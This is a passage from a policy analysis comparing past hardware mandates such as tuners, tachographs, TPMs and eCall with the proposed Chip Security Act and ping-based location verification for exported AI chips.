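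TPMs have also had serious flaws. In 2017 researchers found that a software library from Infineon, a leading TPM maker, generated weak keys, so an attacker could work out the private key from the public key. The library had passed independent security certification. Infineon supplied a fix, but PC makers and owners had to install it. In 2018 researchers reported a flaw in the TPM 2.0 specification that could let an attacker forge the start-up record on some PCs.

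Some discrete TPMs are certified to resist physical attacks at the same "high attack potential" that European tachographs must withstand. Yet in 2021 a security firm obtained a laptop's disk encryption key by reading it from the wiring between the TPM and the processor, without breaking into the chip. Requiring a PIN at start-up prevents that attack. Firmware TPMs have no such wiring, but they are not required to resist physical tampering to the same degree. An AI chip's owner may be the attacker, so a laboratory would have to test the whole accelerator and its connections as well as the security module.

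### Waste and control

Critics of the Windows 11 requirement say it encourages people to discard working computers. The waste is hard to estimate, because the usage figures don't show whether someone upgraded an old PC or bought a new one. Owners can also keep using an old PC by enrolling for updates or switching to another operating system such as Linux. The extensions have postponed the problem for home users, and Gelling (2026), in *Triumph for Windows 10 users as Microsoft extends free support*, welcomed the latest one as a win for consumers. But owners of these PCs will face the same choice after October 2027.

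Microsoft could have kept putting TPMs in PCs without causing this waste. By 2021 its certification rule had been adding them to new models for five years, and they would have kept spreading as people replaced their old machines. Microsoft chose to speed this up by requiring a TPM for Windows 11. That gave software makers a more uniform set of machines sooner but hurt people with older ones. Microsoft and PC makers stood to gain from the new sales.

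The older fear about control has come true only in part. Windows 11 doesn't use the TPM to prevent people from running the programs they choose, and most owners can turn the module off or install Linux. However, some online games companies block players whose PCs fail their anti-cheat checks. They could hardly have required these checks when TPMs were rare, because most of their customers would have failed. If every AI chip supported attestation, cloud customers, insurers and governments could likewise start demanding reports that few data centres could provide before.

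## How conditions on market entry made the features uniform

The table compares the mandates by their means of enforcement. The years run from the detailed rule, which sometimes came well after the statute.

| Feature | Party bound | Market-access condition | Who checks | Years from rule to all new products | Known exemptions | Did it do its job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UHF tuner | Television makers, importers | Import and interstate shipment | Maker | 1.5 | Sets already made | Partly: more stations, but many unprofitable |
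| Digital tuner | Television makers, importers | Import and interstate shipment | Maker | 4.5 | Monitors without tuners, most phones | Yes for reception; effect on the switchover unclear |
| Tachograph | Makers, workshops, hauliers | Type approval | Authorities, laboratories, workshops | 4.5 | Domestic-only vans | Partly: tampering continued |
| Electronic logging device | Trucking companies, vendors | Federal registry listing | Vendor | 2, or 4 where older recorders were in use | Trucks from before 2000 | Hours limits better kept on paper; no proven safety gain |
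| Wiretap capability | Carriers, switch makers | None before sale; court orders and fines | Courts, after a complaint | 6 for the basic functions, 8 for all | Private networks, information services | Yes for carriers' calls, not for encrypted apps |
| V-chip | Television makers, importers | Import and interstate shipment | Maker | 2 | Screens under 13 inches | It worked, but few parents used it |
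| 911 location | Carriers | None before sale; fines | Carrier, using independent trials | No date for new phones; 11 to reach 95% of those in use | Carriers with network-based methods, from the handset target | Mostly, but height data is often unusable |
| HDCP | Licensed makers | Keys and access to films | Maker | No deadline | Displays already sold | No: copying continued |
| Broadcast flag | Receiver makers | Sale (never in force) | FCC, for protection methods | Struck down | Sets already sold | Never tried |
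| eCall | Carmakers | Type approval and registration | Approval authorities | 9 to reach 99.5% of new British cars | Models approved before the deadline | Slightly: about one life saved in Finland in five years |
| TPM 2.0 | PC makers | Windows certification | Microsoft | No single date; new models from 2016 | Special-purpose PCs, some Chinese customers | Stops some attacks; overall effect unmeasured |

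### How the law controls entry

A market-access condition lets a regulator deal with a few dozen makers and importers instead of millions of owners. It also gives companies a stronger reason to comply, because a company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business but earns nothing from a product it can't sell.

In the United States, most electronics normally need FCC *equipment authorisation* before anyone may import or sell them, because nearly every electronic device gives off radio energy, deliberately or as a by-product. Devices that transmit on purpose, such as routers, generally need certification, in which a laboratory tests a sample and an FCC-recognised private body reviews the results. For many other devices, including most computers, a company based in the United States issues a *Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, a form of self-certification. The tests measure radio emissions,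 but Congress and the FCC have since attached other conditions to the authorisation.

American self-certification, backed by the regulator's power to order recalls, and European type approval both put the required equipment in every maker's vehicles, so uniform adoption in cars didn't depend on who checked compliance. The choice of checker mattered much more for recorders in lorries, where some buyers wanted a device that didn't work properly.

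Customs officers can stop a shipment that lacks the right documents, but they rarely test anything. They could compare the model numbers of imported AI chips with a list of approved designs, but they could not tell whether a chip's location check resisted tampering. An import rule would cover American vendors as well as foreign ones, since TSMC makes most of the American vendors' chips in Taiwan, but it would not cover chips shipped directly from Asia to a data centre in a third country.

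Trade law limits how a government may use these conditions. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a product rule must treat foreign goods no worse than domestic ones and restrict trade no more than is needed for a legitimate aim, such as national security. Governments should use international standards where suitable ones exist and prefer performance mandates to design mandates where appropriate. They must notify other members of many new rules and normally allow at least six months before a rule takes effect.

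These limits have stopped at least one hardware mandate. In 2003 China announced that it would require wireless networking equipment sold in the country to use a Chinese encryption method called WAPI, which foreign makers could obtain only by working with selected Chinese companies. The US government objected that this was a trade barrier, and in April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. A US rule for AI chips that depended on a secret American design would be open to the same objection. The US government could invoke the trade agreements' exception for essential security interests, but any other government could use the same exception to justify its own rule.

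### The Covered List

The FCC also uses equipment authorisation to keep out particular makers. Under a law passed in 2020, it publishes the *Covered List* of equipment and services that Congress or an executive agency has found to pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The first entries, in March 2021, named five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Congress then ordered the FCC to stop authorising listed equipment, and the FCC did so in November 2022. Applicants for certification must state that their equipment is not on the list and name a US agent who can accept legal papers. A rule for AI chips could use the agent requirement to make foreign vendors answerable in American courts.

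In December 2025 the FCC listed drones and their critical components "produced in a foreign country", the first time it had listed products based on where they were made. It added routers on the same basis in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July. According to the FCC (2026), the maker's nationality is irrelevant, and production includes any major stage, from design to assembly. American companies such as Netgear have therefore needed special approval for their routers.

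Listing equipment on security grounds is much faster than ordinary rulemaking. The FCC received the security finding on routers on 20 March and listed them three days later, whereas television makers had about 17 months to prepare for the UHF rule. Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026) call the process "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind" in *Tip of the Spear*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight.

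The speed also led to mistakes. About two weeks after listing foreign drones, the FCC had to exempt some of them because the ban was too broad, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. It later exempted toy drones too. Twenty-three days after listing inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels and batteries for use on the grid, the FCC (2026) narrowed the entry to models that work in parallel with the grid. The same notice clarified that the ban covered inverters with wired connections as well as wireless ones.

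A maker can apply for a *conditional approval* that exempts its product. The law firm Steptoe says applicants must disclose their foreign investors and supply chain and submit a plan for manufacturing in the United States. This exchange comes closest to a hardware mandate, because the government offers market access in return for something it wants. It could ask for a security feature in the same way.

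At first the ban applied only to new approvals, so listed companies could keep selling older models. In October 2025 the FCC adopted a procedure for restricting approvals it had already granted. It used this procedure in June 2026 to ban imports and sales of older models from companies listed by 2024, with a partial exception for equipment restricted only in certain uses. The ban took effect on 16 July, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Some distributors objected, including one that said all its revenue came from Hikvision products. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026) acknowledged that businesses would lose sales but gave more weight to security. People who already own the equipment may keep using it.

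Listed companies could also reach the market by selling components to other makers. In July 2026 the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) closed much of that route. The FCC will no longer authorise a device containing a "logic-bearing" component, such as a semiconductor, from a listed company if it would refuse the same device had that company made it. It reasoned that a malicious circuit could undermine a device's software protections, evade antivirus programs and remain for the life of the device. The order took effect on 13 October, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The FCC can now refuse another company's router because it contains a Huawei chip. The same would apply to a server with a Huawei AI chip only if the server counts as telecommunications equipment, the only kind of Huawei equipment on the list.

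The legal basis for the component rule is less secure than for the original ban. Congress explicitly told the FCC to refuse listed equipment. For components, the FCC also relies on its general powers over radio devices. These include a phrase about the "external effects" of apparatus, which the FCC interprets to include effects on national security. The court that struck down the broadcast flag rejected a similarly broad claim in that case. In 2024 the same court upheld most of the Covered List ban but found one of the FCC's definitions "unjustifiably broad".

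CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, estimates that the 2026 listings could cost $5.3 billion over five years. Its members have an interest in a high estimate, but a ban on a whole class of foreign products is bound to be expensive when most routers in America come from abroad.

The Covered List shows how much power an existing approval system can give a government. It is a weaker precedent for making a feature uniform, because a listed company can't get its products approved just by adding a component. It also controls what enters the United States, while location verification is mainly meant to find chips that have left.

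### When one market's rules spread to others

A government's rules can sometimes change products beyond its borders. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the *California effect*, after the state's strict limits on car emissions. Carmakers selling in California had to meet those limits, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to match California's. Companies that already comply with a strict rule may support extending it to others, as Verizon did with the wiretap law.

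Legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar effect in her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*. The European Union can set standards for the world without other governments agreeing, because it is often cheaper for companies to make one product that meets European rules than to make several versions. She argues that this requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who can't easily move out of the regulator's reach, and a product that is costly to make in different versions.

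The earlier cases illustrate the last condition. Ericsson supplied the same interception software to carriers worldwide, so a Greek network received wiretap functions that intruders later abused. Microsoft, by contrast, could easily offer a version of Windows without the TPM requirement, and did so for China and Russia. The UHF tuner requirement had little influence abroad because other countries used different frequencies and broadcasting standards, and manufacturers already built separate televisions for them.

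The United States is a large enough market for AI chips. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The other conditions are weaker. A driver in France needs a car that France will register, but a company can rent computing power from a data centre in another country. Vendors can also make different versions, as Nvidia did when it designed the H20 for China. If location verification were a firmware setting, a vendor could switch it off for customers outside the United States.

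Chinese vendors sell mainly at home, so they could ignore an American rule. Foreign governments might also forbid a security feature that the United States made mandatory, much as China restricted foreign encryption products. Relying on an American rule to spread abroad is therefore a poor substitute for agreement between governments, though it could bring in vendors that depend on American customers.

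### Which conditions explain uniform adoption?

A common deadline mattered for the UHF tuner and the V-chip because a television maker could have undercut its rivals by leaving either one out. HDCP spread without a deadline because televisions without it showed films badly. Location verification is more like the UHF tuner, in that a chip vendor could undercut its rivals by omitting it, so vendors would need a common deadline.

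A feature does not need to be cheap to become universal. HDCP cost a large maker only a few cents per display. The FCC expected a digital tuner to add at least $50, yet every new television still got one. Cost seems to have had more effect on how hard companies resisted. Television makers went to court over the digital tuner but accepted the V-chip, and the telephone companies that sued over wiretap features were mainly concerned about expense.

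Existing standards made adoption faster. Manufacturers had a standard for V-chip ratings before the FCC issued its rules, and all new television sets complied within two years. Carriers waited more than three years for a wiretap standard and then missed their deadline. Attestation for AI chips could build on existing technology, but metering would probably be adopted more slowly, as wiretapping capability was.

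Having few suppliers also helps. Intel and AMD had already put a firmware TPM in many of their processors, and a handful of switch makers served the American telephone network. Logging devices had many more vendors and no independent testing, and the regulator is still removing fraudulent products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts only five major vendors of AI chips. But television makers were more numerous and still complied, so a small number of suppliers is not necessary.

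In every successful mandate, makers that refused the feature would have lost a market they needed. Television makers needed the whole US market, lorry and car makers needed European registration, PC makers needed Windows, and display makers needed access to films. Switch makers faced no pre-sale check, but their customers could not lawfully run a network without the feature. Where companies could refuse and keep selling, as with the Clipper chip and the voluntary version of eCall, few adopted the feature. The evidence is limited because well-known mandates are more likely to be the ones that took effect, and because most cases combined a binding law with an indispensable market. HDCP and the TPM suggest that the market can be enough even when no law requires the feature.

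Uniformity also depended on how the rule defined the product. Makers could avoid the digital tuner requirement by selling monitors, but most buyers wanted a television. Mandates lost more coverage later, when conversations moved to encrypted apps and children's viewing to streaming services, which fell outside the definitions. Nobody had designed these services to avoid a mandate, but they reduced coverage in much the same way. Deliberate avoidance is more likely with AI chips. If a rule applied only above a certain speed, vendors could design chips just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20 under American export controls.

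### How long replacement takes

Even when every new product complies, the old ones remain. Suppose sales are steady and each unit lasts *L* years. Owners then replace 1/*L* of the units each year, so after *t* years the share with the feature is:

share = *t* / *L*

This holds until *t* reaches *L*, when every unit has the feature.

American televisions came close to this pattern. The share of television homes without a UHF set fell from about 90% at the start of 1964 to 45% five years later. The formula gives the same halving if sets lasted about ten years. The match is only rough because some homes bought a second set and kept the first. If televisions still lasted ten years and ATSC 3.0 tuners were required in new sets from 2028, about half of televisions would have one by 2033.

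Cars take much longer. Finland replaces about 3.2% of its cars each year, which implies a life of about 31 years (1/0.032). At that rate, 22% of Finnish cars would have eCall seven years after it became compulsory, but the actual share in 2025 was 12.5%. The share was lower mainly because the rule at first covered only new models, so many new cars lacked eCall in the early years. Exempting existing models therefore delayed Finland's progress by roughly three years.

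AI chips need a different formula because the total is growing so quickly. Suppose total computing capacity multiplies by *g* each year and nobody retires a chip. After *t* years the total is *g*ᵗ times what it was when the rule took effect, and the old chips make up 1/*g*ᵗ of it. The share with the feature is:

share = 1 − *g*⁻ᵗ

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. With *g* = 3, the share after two years is 1 − 1/9, or 89%. In November 2026, Epoch AI put growth over a year at 2.6 times.

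| Growth in total capacity | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 2.6 times a year | 62% | 85% | 98% |
| 1.5 times a year (a sharp slowdown) | 33% | 56% | 80% |

The share would rise faster if owners retired old chips, but the effect may be small at first because companies such as OpenAI rent chips on long contracts and keep them in use for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A slowdown in sales growth would matter more. If sales levelled off, the share would eventually follow the slower *t*/*L* pattern. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI warns that rapid growth may not continue after 2026.

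Even when a high percentage of chips have the feature, a large number of old chips can still lack it. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a rule had taken effect then and capacity had tripled each year, those chips would be only 11% of the total two years later, but all 20 million H100-equivalents would still lack the feature. That is about 12 times the computing power Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

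Because computing capacity is growing, delay also leaves more chips without security features. CNAS estimated that robust features would take 18 months to four years to develop. If capacity tripled each year, the stock of chips without them would be about five times larger after 18 months and 81 times larger after four years. For some years, a simple feature that vendors could add now through firmware might therefore cover more computing power than a stronger one that needed new circuits.

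Old AI chips should be easier to trace than old televisions, at least when the chips belong to the largest owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a regulator could ask those five companies to update or account for their chips. The other 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, is spread among many more owners, who would be harder to track.

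## Proposals for security features in AI chips, 2024–2026

The main American proposal for AI chips is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would make exporters show that chips sent abroad have not ended up in China or another forbidden destination. By 5 December 2026 it had not become law, although lawmakers were considering including it in the annual defence bill. Its sponsors have loosened the requirements, and under the June 2026 text many exporters could comply without adding anything to the chip.

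### From policy papers to the defence bill

Two think-tank papers set out the policy idea in January 2024. The CNAS paper proposed the operating licences described earlier. The other, a RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, examined a similar licensing scheme and a second mechanism, the "fixed set", which lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. This would stop a buyer from combining many small purchases into one large training cluster. Under both proposals, chips with these features might qualify for easier export, which would give vendors an incentive to add them.

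Congress first addressed chip smuggling. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Of these two measures, the Chip Security Act included only tracking. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version, and eight House members from both parties introduced the House version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

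The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding a further revision to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The central requirement changed as follows:

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
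|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A way to verify whether someone has diverted them, which may be an audit | The same |
| How far the Commerce Department must go | As far as existing techniques allow | "To the maximum extent practicable" | As far as its own report to Congress recommends |

The House passed its version of the NDAA on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. Negotiations were continuing that month, and the final text was due in December, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

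On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) called this a significant endorsement of measures that his committee's members want in the defence package. Some Republicans disagree. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued for a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

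### What the June text would require

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have the Commerce Department start assessing possible mechanisms on the day the law took effect, report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If Commerce took the full time allowed for each step, vendors would have 95 days between the draft rule and the final one, far less than television makers had for the UHF rule. Such a short schedule is realistic only for techniques that already exist, and the amendment limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment.

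The final rule would apply to any covered product that someone exports, re-exports or transfers to a new user within a foreign country. A chip security mechanism must make it possible to verify whether the product has gone to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other that Commerce names. The text lists four kinds of mechanism:

1. Periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer was authorised to use the chips.
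2. Periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable.
3. Ping-based location verification using secure software or firmware.
4. Any other method or combination that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

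The first two options need no feature in the chip. If Commerce accepted audits everywhere, the law would create an inspection system rather than a hardware mandate. Similarly, the 911 rules did not require carriers to supply phones with GPS if they located callers through their own networks.

The attestation option suits companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which run their own data centres abroad. "Attestation" here means a company's statement about its stock, not the signed report that a chip produces. To use the option, a company must keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Like self-certification of logging devices, the option relies on companies to tell the truth, but a large cloud company would risk its export licences by lying, whereas a dishonest logging-device vendor could re-register under a new name.

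Rehman, who writes as a layperson, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner who knew the date could bring chips back or explain their absence. European tachograph rules address this problem by requiring unannounced visits to workshops. Commerce could add the same requirement to its regulations, but the text does not oblige it to.

Commerce could also vary the required mechanism by region and company, depending on the risk of diversion. It might demand pings from a little-known cloud company in Malaysia and accept attestations from Microsoft in Germany. This would spare low-risk buyers the expense, but it would give up the uniformity that made the tuner and V-chip mandates work. Smugglers would have a reason to buy through whichever country had the lightest rules.

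A breach would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful offences and civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. Because the maximum fine grows with the size of the order, companies would find it harder to treat as a cost of doing business than the wiretap law's fine of up to $10,000 a day.

### Which chips and companies the text covers

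The text does not apply to any chip in the United States. According to Epoch AI, countries other than the United States and China have received only about 18% of AI computing power since 2022. If that share held, the mandate would cover less than a fifth of new computing power. That may be enough to catch smugglers, who often buy through third countries. But chips bought from an American distributor and smuggled abroad would lack the required feature unless vendors put it in every unit.

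Vendors might well do so, since one version of the firmware is simpler to maintain than two. But the bill does not require it, and American customers who disliked the feature could ask for chips without it.

The rule would apply to chips already abroad only when they moved to another country or changed owners. It would cover more of the installed base than the tuner mandates did, because a second-hand sale would trigger the requirement.

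A foundry such as TSMC would have no duty to provide a mechanism unless it also designed the chip. It might still have to supply information, because Commerce could record each product's location and current user and demand the details it needed from anyone involved in making, selling or guarding the product. For everyone else, the duty attaches to the product, and Commerce would have to specify which companies were responsible. Nvidia and a server manufacturer that exports machines built with Nvidia chips could both be bound.

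Only products designed or marketed for use in data centres count. Ordinary processors, network switches and chips for gaming PCs are exempt, although some gaming chips can run AI models. The definition also covers "functionally equivalent" products, and Commerce would have to update it routinely. This should make evasion harder than it was under the digital tuner rule.

The text is less clear about *kill switches*, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The June text provides only that nothing in it may be "construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. It does not expressly forbid the Secretary from requiring either. Commerce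 might argue that its other export powers still allowed such a requirement, while a vendor would argue that Congress had plainly meant to rule it out. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would settle the question without deferring to Commerce.

In practice, the clause on hardware would lead Commerce to favour firmware. Coverage would expand faster because vendors could update chips they had already sold, but firmware is generally easier to defeat than dedicated circuits.

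Stronger features would come later, if at all. Commerce would have to study possible enhancements within two years of enactment and then annually for three more years. It could require an enhancement up to two years after finishing a study, so the first stronger mechanism might not be compulsory until four years after the law passed. Each study would have to estimate the cost of defeating a mechanism at scale. This is a promising way to write robustness rules, because the sensible comparison for AI chips is between the cost of an attack and the value of the chips it would free. HDCP's licence instead ranks attackers by their tools.

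Commerce could waive any of the requirements, but only after finding that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers could not deal with a large supply of foreign chips that lacked them. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative analysis at least 30 days before the waiver. These conditions are strict, but the waiver reverses the logic of the earlier mandates. Television makers accepted a tuner that raised their prices because every rival had to fit one too, whereas Commerce could excuse chip vendors from this rule if enough of their rivals escaped it.

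### How ping-based verification works

Ping-based verification is the only technical method the bill names. A trusted "landmark" server times the chip's signed reply and calculates how far away the chip could be:

maximum distance = signal speed × (reply time − minimum signing time) ÷ 2

Suppose a company has permission to use some chips in Johor, at the southern tip of Malaysia, and a landmark server stands in nearby Singapore. A chip replies to the server in 6 milliseconds, of which signing takes at least 1 millisecond, so the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds. At 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, the round trip was at most 1,000 kilometres, which puts the chip within 500 kilometres of Singapore. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland.

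A smuggler might try to save time by sending the signal by radio, which travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The limit would then be 750 kilometres, still far short of Hainan. The table gives the shortest possible round trip from Singapore to several places, excluding signing time.

| Place | Distance from Singapore | By fibre | By radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru | 25 km | 0.3 ms | 0.2 ms |
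| Bangkok | 1,400 km | 14 ms | 9 ms |
| Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |

Suppose the owner says a chip is in Johor, and its reply to the server takes 30 milliseconds. The chip could be up to 2,900 kilometres away, a range that includes Shenzhen, or it could be in Johor on a congested network. Because congestion only adds delay, the server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply. If that reply still takes 30 milliseconds, the owner has failed to show that the chip is in Johor, though the test does not prove that it is in China.

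A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, so a useful rule has to put the burden of proof on the owner and treat a missing response as a failure. Some legitimate data centres are also kept offline for security. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, cites on-site audits as the alternative for these sites.

The method works poorly near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, and a signal takes only 1.4 milliseconds to travel that distance and back by fibre. Ordinary delays in network equipment could easily exceed that, so pings would seldom prove which side of the border a chip was on.

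False alarms could be as troublesome as they have been for eCall. If exporters checked a million chips every week and 0.1% failed for innocent reasons, 1,000 failures a week would need explaining. The June text would let Commerce require reports of failed checks after the owner has had a reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. It sets no limit on how many false alarms a mechanism may produce.

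### The case for requiring location checks

The case for the bill has grown stronger since its introduction, because few people now deny the smuggling. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in Foundation for American Innovation, *The Chip Security Act*). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The government can hardly enforce its existing export restrictions if it cannot tell where chips go after export.

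Supporters also argue that the technology is ready. Foster said in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already contained much of what tracking would need, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a small team of generalist software engineers used readily available software to build a working ping-based prototype on an Nvidia H100 in a few weeks. If the method requires only new firmware, it could also locate chips that Nvidia has already exported.

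The prototype shows that a chip can prove its location when its owner cooperates, but not how the software would stand up to an owner with skilled engineers and millions of dollars at stake. Software attacks are especially worrying because once someone finds one, others may be able to use it on every chip of the same model.

The CAIS Action Fund also argues that nobody will deploy the technology on a global scale without a requirement, but trade associations want it "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. UHF broadcasting and eCall both stalled in this way until a government set a date. The comparison is imperfect because those systems needed several industries to act at once, whereas Nvidia alone could validate location checks on much of the world's stock of AI chips.

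Support for the bill extends well beyond AI safety groups. FDD Action, which lobbies for a tougher policy towards China, backs it. Dorsey (2026) also backs it in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation that describes delay-based checks as one of the most promising solutions. Companies that sell location-verification technology support it too. Like the small firms that developed phone-location systems in the 1990s, they would profit from a mandate, so their assurances about readiness deserve some caution.

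### The industry's objections

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, joined TechNet and other groups in urging Congress to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026 the association opposed the bill again, calling its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

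Two of the earlier cases partly support the objection. The FCC lost in court after it ordered a tuner standard that manufacturers had not yet met across their production, and American phone companies missed a series of deadlines for locating 911 callers. But the FCC's 2018 trials of height measurement suggest a remedy that would not require years of study. A similar trial for AI chips could include a team paid to try to deceive the location check.

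The bill's sponsors have met many of the association's demands since its first letter. The June text adds a feasibility and cost assessment before any rule and repeated consultation with industry. It also extends the deadline and gives the option of avoiding chip features altogether. Rehman assumes that industry pressure led to the longer deadlines.

The association's claim of infeasibility has also lost credibility. According to the CAIS Action Fund, Nvidia had already described software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop". On 12 November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had gone further in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he recalled them responding "yeah, of course we can do this" when he raised the bill's measures in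 technical discussions.

Foster cosponsors the bill, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account is still plausible because it fits both the earlier statement and what Nvidia did two weeks later, but it does not show how well the measures would resist tampering.

### Nvidia's warning about backdoors

Nvidia's public argument was mainly about trust. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published the statement "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He wrote that a control built into a chip for the government's use would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as proof. He rejected the comparison with "find my phone" services because phone owners choose whether to use them.

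The comparison with Clipper fits a remote kill switch or a licence that someone else can revoke well. It fits location checks much less well, because a landmark server cannot read a chip's data or shut the chip down. Transformer pointed out that delay-based tracking needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and that the bill requires neither.

Even pings carry some risk, because the software that answers them needs access to the chip's secret key, and a flaw in that software might let an attacker in. The wiretap functions that intruders abused in Greece were also meant only for lawful use. The June text would require Commerce to consider whether each proposed enhancement introduced new vulnerabilities, but that duty does not clearly apply to the first set of mechanisms.

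Nvidia worries that foreign customers will not draw these distinctions and may buy from other vendors if they believe the US government can monitor or control American chips. Foreign customers were expected to avoid Clipper phones for the same reason.

China's reaction gave some support to Nvidia's objections. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The US government had agreed that month to let H20 sales resume, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Epoch AI estimates that shipments remained very low in the third quarter.

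It is unclear how much of this was about security. China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, and new American licences were slow to arrive. The Chinese government had kept out foreign TPMs on security grounds many years earlier, when no US law required them. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how customers would react in countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which have no comparable industry to protect. They might accept a location check to get the best chips, particularly if the United States relaxed its export limits in return. Under the June text, Commerce must consider such relaxations, as CNAS and RAND proposed in 2024.

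### Nvidia's own location requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in. It was optional, and Nvidia would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America.

On 30 November 2026, with Huang about to appear before Congress, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tool will verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, according to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026).

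This is a private condition of supply, like the HDCP licence. Nvidia can impose it because neoclouds need its chips, but the condition covers only Nvidia's products and one group of customers. A neocloud that objects can buy from AMD. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He called for industry and government to work together.

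He did not endorse the Chip Security Act, but Nvidia now bears costs that its competitors can avoid, which gives it a reason to want them bound by the same rule, as Verizon had with the wiretap law. Nvidia would presumably prefer a law that Fleet Intelligence is enough to satisfy, and the June text would allow Commerce to accept it as sufficient.

### What export control cannot reach

The Chip Security Act would make a security mechanism a condition of export, whereas the FCC could keep televisions without a UHF tuner out of the American market. An American vendor that refused to comply with the Act could still sell at home, where most AI computing power goes. But it would lose its foreign customers, so most vendors with foreign sales would probably comply.

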